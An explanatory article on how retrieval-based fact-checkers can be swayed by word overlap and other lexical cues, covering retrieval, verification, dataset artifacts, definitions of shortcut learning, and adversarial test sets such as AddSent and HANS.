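# Shortcut learning and lexical cues in retrieval-based fact-checking

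## How a retrieval-based fact-checker handles a claim

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge a statement, called the claim, against written sources. A retrieval-based fact-checker searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a store of web pages, for passages about the claim, called the evidence. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. This decision is called the verdict. Researchers have proposed such systems as aids for journalists, moderators and other professionals and amateurs who check claims.

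The verdict should depend on the meaning of the evidence, not its wording. But every component of the system compares one text with another, so wording can affect the outcome at each step.

### One claim and three passages

Take an invented claim: "The Lindal bridge closed in 2019 after an inspection." Three invented passages bear on it.

| Passage | Text | Correct verdict | Word overlap with the claim |
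| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | "The Lindal bridge never closed in 2019; the inspection found no fault." | refutes | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| B | "In 2019 the council shut the Lindal crossing to traffic once engineers had examined it." | supports | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| C | "The Lindal bridge was due for an inspection in 2019." | not enough information | 4/6 = 0.67 |

A and B cannot both be true, because one is true only if the bridge stayed open and the other only if it shut. C could be true in either case.

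The last column gives the Jaccard overlap, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(c,p)=\frac{|W_c\cap W_p|}{|W_c\cup W_p|}$$

The sets here contain only content words, so they exclude words such as "the", "in" and "after". The claim has five content words: "Lindal", "bridge", "closed", "2019" and "inspection". Passage A contains all five and adds "never", "found", "no" and "fault", so its overlap is 5/9. The negations count as content words because they change the meaning; without them, A's overlap would be 5/7. Passage B uses "shut" for "closed", "crossing" for "bridge" and "examined" for "inspection", so it shares only the name and the year with the claim. The only passage that supports the claim therefore has the lowest overlap, while a passage that neither supports nor refutes it has the highest.

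Real evidence is longer than one sentence and overlaps much less with the claim. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured the mean overlap between claims and gold evidence, which is the evidence that human annotators marked as correct, in four datasets. The mean ranged from 0.047, for social-media posts about climate compared with scientific abstracts, to 0.122, for climate claims compared with Wikipedia.

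"Not enough information" (NEI) is the easiest of the three verdicts to misread, since it does not mean that the claim is doubtful. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) treats it as a property of the claim and the evidence together. The Lindal claim, for example, is NEI given C and supported given B. The line between NEI and "refutes" is partly a convention. The guidelines for FEVER, a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia, advised annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI when the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships.

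### The retriever

Systems divide the work differently. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification, while Usmanova and colleagues describe two stages, retrieving and verifying. Most designs can be described with three components: a retriever that searches the whole collection, a re-ranker that reorders the results, and a verifier that uses the best passages to give a verdict on the claim. Some newer systems can search again if the verifier's confidence is low.

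The retriever compares the claim, or a query made from it, with every passage in the collection. Lexical retrieval does so by counting shared words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a probabilistic model of relevance. For a query q and a passage d the score is

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\overline{dl}}\right)}$$

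The sum runs over the words t of the query, and a word that does not occur in the passage adds nothing. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for words that occur in fewer passages of the collection, so a match on "Lindal" counts for more than a match on "2019". The fraction depends on f, the number of times the word occurs in the passage. With the usual setting of k₁ = 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 1, two give 1.43, and the value stays below 2.5 however often the word is repeated. The last term compares the passage's length, |d|, with the average, and b (usually 0.75) sets how much the score is reduced for long passages.

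The formula does not take into account what a passage asserts. If every word had an IDF of 1 and the average passage length were that of the three Lindal passages, C would score 4.67, A 4.54 and B 1.92. A should rank high, because a refuting passage is as relevant as a supporting one, but B's low score is a problem.

Claims are also awkward search queries. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) point out in *FEVER* that a question usually contains what a search needs to find the answer, while a false claim may lack the words its refutation uses. A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes their example, "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", but a search for "Fiji" won't find that sentence.

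Dense retrieval is meant to get around this. A neural network called the encoder turns the claim and each passage into vectors (lists of some hundreds of numbers), and the retriever ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the claim's. Training is intended to give texts of similar meaning nearby vectors, so that "shut the crossing" can match "closed the bridge" even though they share no content words. However, tests have found that dense rankers also favour passages that share words with the claim.

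In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) compared BM25, dense retrieval and a mix of the two on 166 scientific claims. The task was fairly easy, because the right abstract was known and the retriever only had to find the right sentence in it. BM25 ranked a gold sentence first for 49% of claims, dense retrieval for 55%, and a weighted sum of their scores (nine parts dense to one part BM25) for 56%. The weighted sum beat dense retrieval by a single claim, and its weights were chosen on the same set of claims, so the result is not evidence for mixing. When the retriever has to search a whole collection, which method does better depends on the collection. On scientific abstracts, Usmanova and colleagues found that a dense system placed 73% of gold documents among the first five results, against 22% for plain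 word matching. On web pages, the dense system placed 7%, against 13% for word matching.

### The re-ranker

A dense retriever usually encodes the collection before any claim arrives, so a passage's vector cannot depend on the claim. A re-ranker then processes each shortlisted passage together with the claim, as one input. It runs second because it needs more computation per passage.

The baseline system for real-world claims in *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) searches the web using the claim's verbs, nouns and adjectives, along with some generated questions, and keeps the first 30 results of each search. BM25 then selects 100 sentences from those pages. A language model writes a question that each sentence would answer, and a fine-tuned BERT model picks only the three best question-answer pairs. Because "never" and "not" are adverbs, the keyword query leaves them out, so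 the claim that a bridge closed and the claim that it never closed produce much the same query. This is fine for searching, but a later component has to detect the difference.

The cut-offs matter more because they can remove the passage that proves a claim. If B is true and the collection contains both B and C, BM25 ranks C above B no matter how rare each word is, because C is shorter and contains every claim word that B contains, plus "bridge" and "inspection". A good re-ranker could reverse that order if it receives both passages. But if the shortlist ends after C, the verifier will answer NEI, which is correct for the evidence it received, even though the collection could have proved the claim.

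### The verifier

The verifier's task is close to natural language inference (NLI), in which a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In fact-checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, so the labels become supports, refutes and not enough information (NEI). Thorne and colleagues note that a fact-checker has to find its evidence, whereas an NLI model is given the premise.

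*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical older design, which joins the selected sentences, a separator and the claim into one input for a BERT-style model and trains the model to output a probability for each verdict. Current systems more often prompt a large language model (LLM) with the claim and the passages. In both designs, the model receives the claim and the evidence as words, and it can use any regularity in those words that predicted the right answer in training. A verifier that relied on word overlap alone would rate C as the best support and B as the worst.

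It also matters whether the verifier reads the passages one at a time or together. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave the same five sentences per claim to an NLI model, which scored each sentence separately, and to LLMs, which read all five at once. On macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, the best LLM (Qwen3 8B) scored 0.79 and the NLI model 0.32. The rule for combining the five NLI results probably explains a good part of this gap. It discards the neutral probabilities, rescales the support and contradiction probabilities to add up to one, and picks whichever reaches 0.52. It can therefore return NEI (not enough information) only when both fall between 0.48 and 0.52, yet half the claims in the benchmark are NEI. The benchmark is also flawed because all its contradicted claims come from one source dataset and all its NEI claims from another, so a model could score higher by telling the two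 sources apart.

In recent systems, the verifier may never receive the original passage. In HerO 2, described in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025), an LLM first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, which serve as the query. Dense retrieval then fetches ten documents. A second LLM condenses each document to a paragraph, writes a question about that paragraph, and rewrites the paragraph as an answer. A third LLM gives the verdict from the claim and the ten question–answer pairs, so most of the wording that could sway the verdict is written by other models.

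### How the datasets were built

Most of the gold labels (the verdicts that annotators marked as correct) in research on this subject come from three datasets. The way people wrote the claims in these datasets explains much of what models learned from them.

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had annotators write short claims from single Wikipedia sentences and then alter them in six ways, including paraphrase, negation and swapping one entity for another. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled the 185,445 claims and marked the evidence. Most writers in the trials struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the interface highlighted the word to discourage its use, but the claims still ended up with lexical cues.

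Wadden and colleagues built SciFact from sentences in which one scientific paper cites another. Writers turned these sentences into claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract, and an expert added negated versions while avoiding obvious words like "not". Together these made 1,409 claims. Other annotators labelled each claim against the cited abstract and marked the sentences that justified the label.

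AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. Annotators broke each check into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool limited to pages older than the claim. A second annotator then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. Claims were dropped if the two verdicts still differed after another round. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), AVeriTeC has a fourth label, for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and provides about 1,000 web articles per claim for offline searching.

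FEVER's NotEnoughInfo claims have no annotated evidence, so anyone training a verifier has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page nearest to the claim. Their better model was more accurate with random sentences when tested on its own (88% against 81%). In the full system, which was also scored on its evidence, the model trained with random sentences did worse (24% against 33%) because it mistook related but uninformative passages for support or refutation. Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models in 2026.

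### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. It overstates a system's ability when one label dominates. Journalists mostly check dubious claims, and 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are refuted, so a program that always answers "refutes" scores 0.62.

F1 looks at one label at a time. Precision is the share of the system's "refutes" verdicts that are right, recall is the share of truly refuted claims that it catches, and F1 combines them:

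$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. The program that always answers "refutes" gets an F1 of 0.77 on that label and zero on the other three, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

Accuracy and F1 can rank systems differently. Yoon and colleagues tried three LLMs as the verifier in HerO 2. The models' F1 scores (presumably macro-averaged) were nearly equal, at 0.382, 0.385 and 0.384, but their accuracies were 0.692, 0.674 and 0.588. Since 61% of the claims in that development set are refuted, the last model was less accurate than a system that always answers "refuted".

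Neither measure accounts for the evidence behind a verdict. In 2018 the FEVER baseline labelled 50.9% of test claims correctly, but only 31.9% when "supports" and "refutes" verdicts also had to come with the right evidence sentences. In 58% of the faulty outputs that Thorne and colleagues examined by hand, retrieval had found no correct evidence. Retrieval was still a bottleneck in 2026. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved passages with gold evidence, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets. A wrong verdict may therefore come from retrieval rather than the verifier, so a test of whether wording sways the verifier has to hold the retrieved passages fixed.

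## When a lexical cue is a shortcut

A verifier that answers "refutes" whenever a passage contains "never" classifies passage A about the Lindal bridge correctly. It would also classify many real passages correctly, because writers often use "never" to deny things. Whether this rule counts as a shortcut depends on the definition of "shortcut", and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones.

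Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Unlike a rule that fits only the training examples, a shortcut also works on a test set drawn from the same source. It fails on data collected or built differently, where the intended rule still works. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both predicted the label equally well in training, so nothing in the data favoured the intended rule.

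An ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut, and someone has to decide which rule is intended. That is fairly easy in fact-checking, because the verdict should depend on whether the content of the evidence supports or contradicts the claim.

### Artifacts, stored facts and useful words

An annotation artifact is a property of a dataset, whereas a shortcut is a rule a model has learned. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of "cat" and "sleeping", which are associated with the contradiction label in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The "not" in many of FEVER's false claims is similar. A model trained on data with an artifact can learn a shortcut from it, but may not.

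In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, on inference data. They tested it on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words although the second didn't follow from the first. The model got 10% of these pairs right after one pass through the training data and 77% after six. Its accuracy on the ordinary validation set rose only from 86% to 87%. The model had learned a different rule from the same data, with the same artifacts. Larger models also relied less on word overlap.

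A model can also base its verdict on facts it learned in training. For example, the claim might be that Brasília is the capital of Brazil, while the passage only describes the city's architecture. The correct verdict is NEI, but a model that has learned the fact may answer "supports". This error is not a lexical shortcut, and rewording the claim or the passage probably wouldn't change the answer.

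Nor is every use of a word a shortcut. A shared name such as "Lindal" is a good reason to fetch a passage, though a poor reason to believe the claim. The verifier needs individual words too. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two ways in which a feature x can matter to a label y:

$$PN=P(Y_{\neg x}\neq y\mid x,\,y)\qquad PS=P(Y_{x}=y\mid \neg x,\,\neg y)$$

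The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. The director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative should ignore it. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Without "never", passage A would no longer deny the closure, but adding "never" to an arbitrary passage seldom makes it refute the claim.

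Word overlap, like negation, is a necessary feature but not a sufficient one. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but it wouldn't if "actor" in the second sentence were replaced with "teacher", or "paid" with "liked". Still, many pairs with high overlap aren't entailments. On this account, a verifier should use "never" and shared words, but it shouldn't ignore the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues also found that removing such necessary features from a model's internal representation substantially hurt its performance.

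### The competency argument

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, and each piece alone carries little information about the whole. "Amazing" usually praises a film, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.
2. A competent speaker knows this and doesn't judge a review by that word alone.
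3. A test of language understanding should therefore give no credit for doing so. For every single feature $x_i$, each of the $|Y|$ labels should be equally likely: $p(y\mid x_i)=1/|Y|$.
4. If a single feature does predict the label in some dataset, the correlation reflects how people chose words or collected examples. Every such correlation is therefore spurious.

They call a task that meets the condition in step 3 a competency problem. In such a task, if "supports" and "refutes" were the only verdicts, half of all claims containing "never" would have to be true.

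Most people would accept the first two steps. The third is about what a test should measure, and Gardner and colleagues concede that "amazing" is a useful feature for someone who only wants reviews sorted correctly. A fact-checker that answers "refutes" to every sensational claim could be useful in the same way if most sensational claims are false. But fact-checking is closer to the competency case, because a fact-checker presents its verdict as a finding about the evidence. If it could have given the same verdict without reading the evidence, the verdict is misleading even when it's correct.

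They also show how easily artifacts arise. Suppose a word goes equally often with two labels, but dataset writers discard a fraction r of the examples in which it appears with label 0. For every example kept with label 1, they keep 1 − r with label 0, so the share with label 1 is

$$p(y=1\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With r = 0.1 the share is 0.526. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 0.526 and makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is

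$$z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and n the number of times the word occurs. For a share of 0.526, z is about 0.5 at 100 occurrences and about 5.3 at 10,000. That would pass even a threshold of about 5, which is roughly what a correction for testing SNLI's 28,000 different words requires. Gardner and colleagues applied such a test to SNLI and found a very large number of words over the line, including "for" and "to".

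To see whether models use these correlations, the researchers gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. They compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The model gave each label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was a word strongly tied to that label. As the researchers acknowledge, one-word inputs are nothing like real ones, so this is weak evidence about how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

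### Why correlation is not enough

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a correlation between a word and a label is one thing, and the word's influence on the label is another. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "the movie" usually leaves the sentiment of the sentence as it was. The reverse can happen as well. Here are four pairs about the Lindal bridge, all equally common:

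| Claim | Passage | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge closed. | The bridge closed. | supports |
| The bridge closed. | The bridge never closed. | refutes |
| The bridge never closed. | The bridge closed. | refutes |
| The bridge never closed. | The bridge never closed. | supports |

A claim containing "never" appears once with each verdict, and so does a passage containing "never". Neither cue predicts the verdict on its own, so the set satisfies Gardner's condition, even though adding or removing either "never" reverses the correct verdict.

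The balance is also fragile. If the second row became slightly more common than the others, "never" in the passage would start to predict "refutes", even though no annotator had done anything wrong. Eisenstein shows this with a toy grammar for food reviews. Every word in it is uninformative only if the writer uses negation exactly half the time in both positive and negative reviews. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, so he expects wholly uninformative words to be extremely rare. He concludes that finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, and that the ones to remove are those where the word predicts the label without affecting it.

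Schwartz and Stanovsky criticise the remedy of balancing datasets until no cue is left. Balancing single words is not enough. In a training set made up of "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", every word appears equally often with praise and criticism, but a model can still memorise "very good" as praise and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing combinations of words as well can leave nothing to learn, because each row of the bridge table would have to appear equally often with both verdicts. They leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would work.

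They also argue that balancing is undesirable because it removes default knowledge, such as who is president, which readers need when a text leaves things unstated. This matters less for a fact-checker, because it can answer NEI when the evidence doesn't address the claim. Answering from default knowledge in that case would be the Brasília error.

These objections show that step 4 cannot diagnose faults, because almost any large dataset would fail it. They are weaker against step 3 as advice for building tests. The bridge table is a good small test because no single word predicts the answer.

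### Counterfactual invariance

If correlation can't settle the matter, the alternative is to change a text and see what happens to the output. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the requirement formally. Let Z be a property that shouldn't affect the output, such as the tone of a claim, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

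$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

A verifier that is invariant to tone gives the same verdict on a claim whether its author wrote it soberly or breathlessly.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that such data can at least show a model violates. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose. If the label shaped the text, as when a reviewer writes with a star rating in mind, an invariant model's outputs should be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the text led to the label, as when readers vote on how helpful a review is, the outputs should in some cases be independent of Z across the whole dataset.

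These conditions can conflict. Suppose 80% of the sensational claims in a collection are false and 50% of the sober ones are. A perfect fact-checker would answer "refutes" for 80% of the sensational claims and 50% of the sober ones. This would satisfy the same-label condition but violate the overall one. So a gap in verdict rates between sensational and sober claims doesn't show that tone affected the verdicts. FEVER fits neither description neatly, since its writers altered claims before other annotators labelled them.

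A tester who can edit the claim avoids most of this difficulty, because the edit supplies the second version of the text. It is still hard to change the tone without changing anything else.

### A two-part definition

Invariance isn't enough by itself. A program that always answers "refutes" satisfies the equation for every property Z, and it never uses the evidence. The definition therefore needs a second part. A fact-checker is steered by wording if it makes either of these errors:

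1. A needless change: it gives a different verdict after an edit that leaves the meaning of claim and evidence unchanged.
2. A missed reversal: it gives the same verdict after a small edit that reverses the correct one, from "supports" to "refutes" or back.

The program that always answers "refutes" never changes its verdict after a harmless rewording, but it misses every reversal. A program that picks one of the three verdicts at random misses only a third of reversals, but it changes its verdict on two thirds of harmless rewordings. Testing for only one of these errors would make one of the programs look much better than it is.

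A verifier that relies on word overlap can make both errors on the same claim. Suppose it answers "supports" when the Jaccard overlap is above 0.5 and "refutes" otherwise. A passage that repeats the Lindal claim word for word has an overlap of 1. Inserting "never" before "closed" reverses the passage's meaning but lowers the overlap only to 5/6, or 0.83, so the verifier still answers "supports". Passage B does support the claim, but its overlap is 0.18, so the verifier answers "refutes".

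Earlier work describes the same pair of errors under other names. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, contrast oversensitive models, which react to changes that don't matter, with overstable ones, which miss important ones. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) pairs invariance tests with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label.

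Reducing one error can increase the other. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the then-standard models BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, then searched for synonym swaps that changed a correct answer and antonym swaps that failed to change it. The SAFER method swaps in random synonyms during training to make a model robust to them. Their own method also trains on antonyms, teaching the model to treat them as different from the original words. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

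| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
| SAFER | 11% | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 26% | 34% | 28% | 33% |

SAFER clearly did best on synonyms, but it made both models worse at noticing antonyms. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the words were swapped automatically. One synonym swap turned "have continued to operate" into "have incessant to operate", which is ungrammatical, and Chen and colleagues note that an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

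An edit can also fail to expose a shortcut. Suppose the earlier rule now answers "refutes" whenever "never" appears in either the claim or the passage. If the claim is that the bridge closed, adding "never" to a supporting passage changes both the correct verdict and the rule's verdict to "refutes", so the rule looks sound. If the claim is that the bridge never closed, the same edit changes the correct verdict from "refutes" to "supports", but the rule answers "refutes" both times.

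Joshi and colleagues argue that a tester has to keep a necessary word in place and change something else. But the changed text can also cause errors. They tested RoBERTa-large on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. It got 94% right on pairs from the validation set of MNLI, the inference dataset it was trained on, but 56% on pairs from HANS, a challenge set. The HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

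A model can also miss a reversal because of facts it learned in training. If an edited passage names Rio de Janeiro as Brazil's capital, the model may still answer "supports" to the claim that Brasília is the capital. Testing with claims about invented things, like the Lindal bridge, largely rules out this explanation.

### Hard cases

Jia and Liang observe that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so deciding which ones don't is important. A workable test is to ask whether any situation would make one version true and the other false.

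Adding a hedge fails this test. If passage B said that the council "probably" shut the crossing, it could be accurate even if the bridge had stayed open. HANS treats hedges the same way: "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail that they did. The correct verdict on the Lindal claim would move from "supports" to NEI, so a system would be right to change its answer. A system that still answered "supports" would be wrong, but it wouldn't have missed a reversal, because the hedged passage doesn't contradict the claim. Hedged pairs need a new gold label and belong in an ordinary accuracy score.

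Some loaded terms change what a claim asserts, and others don't. "Shockingly, the Lindal bridge closed in 2019 after an inspection" adds the writer's attitude but no further fact to check, so the verdict should stay the same. If claims expressing shock were false more often than claims in a calm tone, "shockingly" would be a cue in Eisenstein's sense, because it would help predict the verdict without affecting which verdict is correct. "After a botched inspection", however, adds a fact to check, and passage B contains nothing about the quality of the inspection.

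Some passages quote a claim in order to deny it, such as "The statement 'The Lindal bridge closed in 2019 after an inspection' is false." The overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, higher than for any of the three original passages, and the correct verdict is "refutes". Changing "false" to "true" reverses the verdict but leaves the overlap at 0.71, so the pair is a good test for missed reversals. The correct verdict is less clear for "The mayor denies that the Lindal bridge closed in 2019", which reports a denial. Whether the mayor's denial refutes the claim depends on the annotation guidelines, and the tester has to settle this before running the system.

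Rewording a claim can also make it ambiguous. In the reordered version "The Lindal bridge closed after an inspection in 2019", 2019 could be the year of the closure or only the year of the inspection. Passage B supports the claim if 2019 is the year of the closure, but if it is the year of the inspection, the correct verdict is NEI, since B gives no date for the engineers' visit.

Models don't necessarily detect such ambiguity. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The classifier labeled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing the answer back to the input all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models abstain or ask the user in such cases. NEI is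 an imperfect substitute because the problem is an ambiguous claim rather than missing evidence. A pair with an ambiguous claim should count neither as a needless change nor as a missed reversal, since more than one verdict is defensible.

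## Word overlap in question answering and inference

Researchers first documented reliance on word overlap in NLI and reading comprehension, two tasks close to fact-checking. In reading comprehension, a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used models far smaller than current ones.

### A misleading sentence at the end of the passage

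Jia and Liang worked with SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a string of words in the paragraph, and F1 here measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct one. Their main method, AddSent, appends a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
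2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It turns both into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others discard sentences that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer.

AddSent then tries each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score most. Sixteen published models averaged 75.4 F1 on the original paragraphs and 36.4 on the altered ones. One model correctly answered that John Elway was the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, but switched to Jeff Dean when an added sentence gave Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The correct answer had not changed, but the model did not detect a difference in meaning between the added sentence and the question.

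Choosing the worst of up to five sentences exaggerates the problem. With one sentence picked at random, the sixteen models averaged about 47. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 in that condition, so the sentences didn't confuse people much.

Shared words explain only part of the loss. On four of the models, Jia and Liang also appended ten-word strings of gibberish, searching for the strings that lowered the models' scores the most. Strings of common English words cut the average score from about 76 to 46.1. When the search could also use words from the question, the average fell to 6.7.

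Later datasets built on this. According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), AddSent-Diverse varied the added sentences so that models couldn't learn to spot them from superficial clues, and SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. These unanswerable questions correspond to NEI claims in fact-checking.

### Answering without the question or the passage

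Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether existing models needed both the question and the passage. They replaced either the questions with random ones or the passages with gibberish that still contained the possible answers. Researchers call a model tested this way a partial-input baseline, because its score measures how well one part of the input alone predicts the answer.

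| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions (accuracy) | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (accuracy) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The rows don't all use the same model, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses from ten candidates the word missing from the next sentence. It did slightly better on prepositions without the story, presumably because the words around the gap are usually enough to determine which preposition fits. In the other two fill-in tasks, the missing item is a name from a news text. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about the people in Who-did-What. The CNN dataset replaces names with placeholders, which may be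 why the partial inputs were much less useful there.

Models given only the question or only the passage score poorly on SQuAD, yet adding one sentence to the passage halved the scores of models given both. These results are compatible because an overlap shortcut needs both texts, so removing either one disables the shortcut along with the intended rule. A poor score from a partial-input baseline therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of overlap cues. Guessing also rarely works on SQuAD, because the answer could be almost any string in the passage. It is much easier in fact-checking, where there are only three verdicts, and models that see only the claim have done well on some fact-checking datasets.

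### Questions meant to need two passages

HotpotQA questions are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, as checking some claims does. Each question comes with those two gold paragraphs and eight distractors, chosen for sharing words with the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

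One version of BERT reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. It can't combine facts from two paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 F1. The best published system scored 69.8, though on a separate test set. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, people scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the gold paragraphs removed.

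Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, usually because they contained no other possible answer of the right type, such as a second animal. Another 26 contained more detail than needed to find the answer, 8 had their whole answer in one place, and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

This shortcut relies mostly on the expected answer type and less on word overlap. When the researchers cut each question to five words starting from "who", "what" or a similar word, the model still scored 52.1.

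They also tried harder distractors, paragraphs that the model predicted would contain the answer. Its score fell to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back to 60.1. The model still read one paragraph at a time, so it hadn't learned to combine facts. Similarly, a correct verdict on a claim that needs two passages doesn't prove that the verifier used both. *MuSiQue* (2021) builds questions from simpler ones, so that the answer to one appears in the next, and selects combinations that require both.

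### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested word overlap more directly. They suspected that NLI models were using three simple rules, or heuristics, so they built HANS, a challenge set. A challenge set contains examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The last column below adds invented fact-checking examples.

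| Heuristic | Assumption | HANS example: premise → wrong conclusion | Evidence → claim it doesn't support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | "The contractor sued the council" → "The council sued the contractor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | "The road to the Lindal bridge closed in 2019" → "The Lindal bridge closed in 2019" |
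| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | "If the Lindal bridge closed in 2019, the records are wrong" → "The Lindal bridge closed in 2019" |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. For each, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples per template. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, because a model could reject an implausible sentence like "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed pair was a contradiction or neutral.

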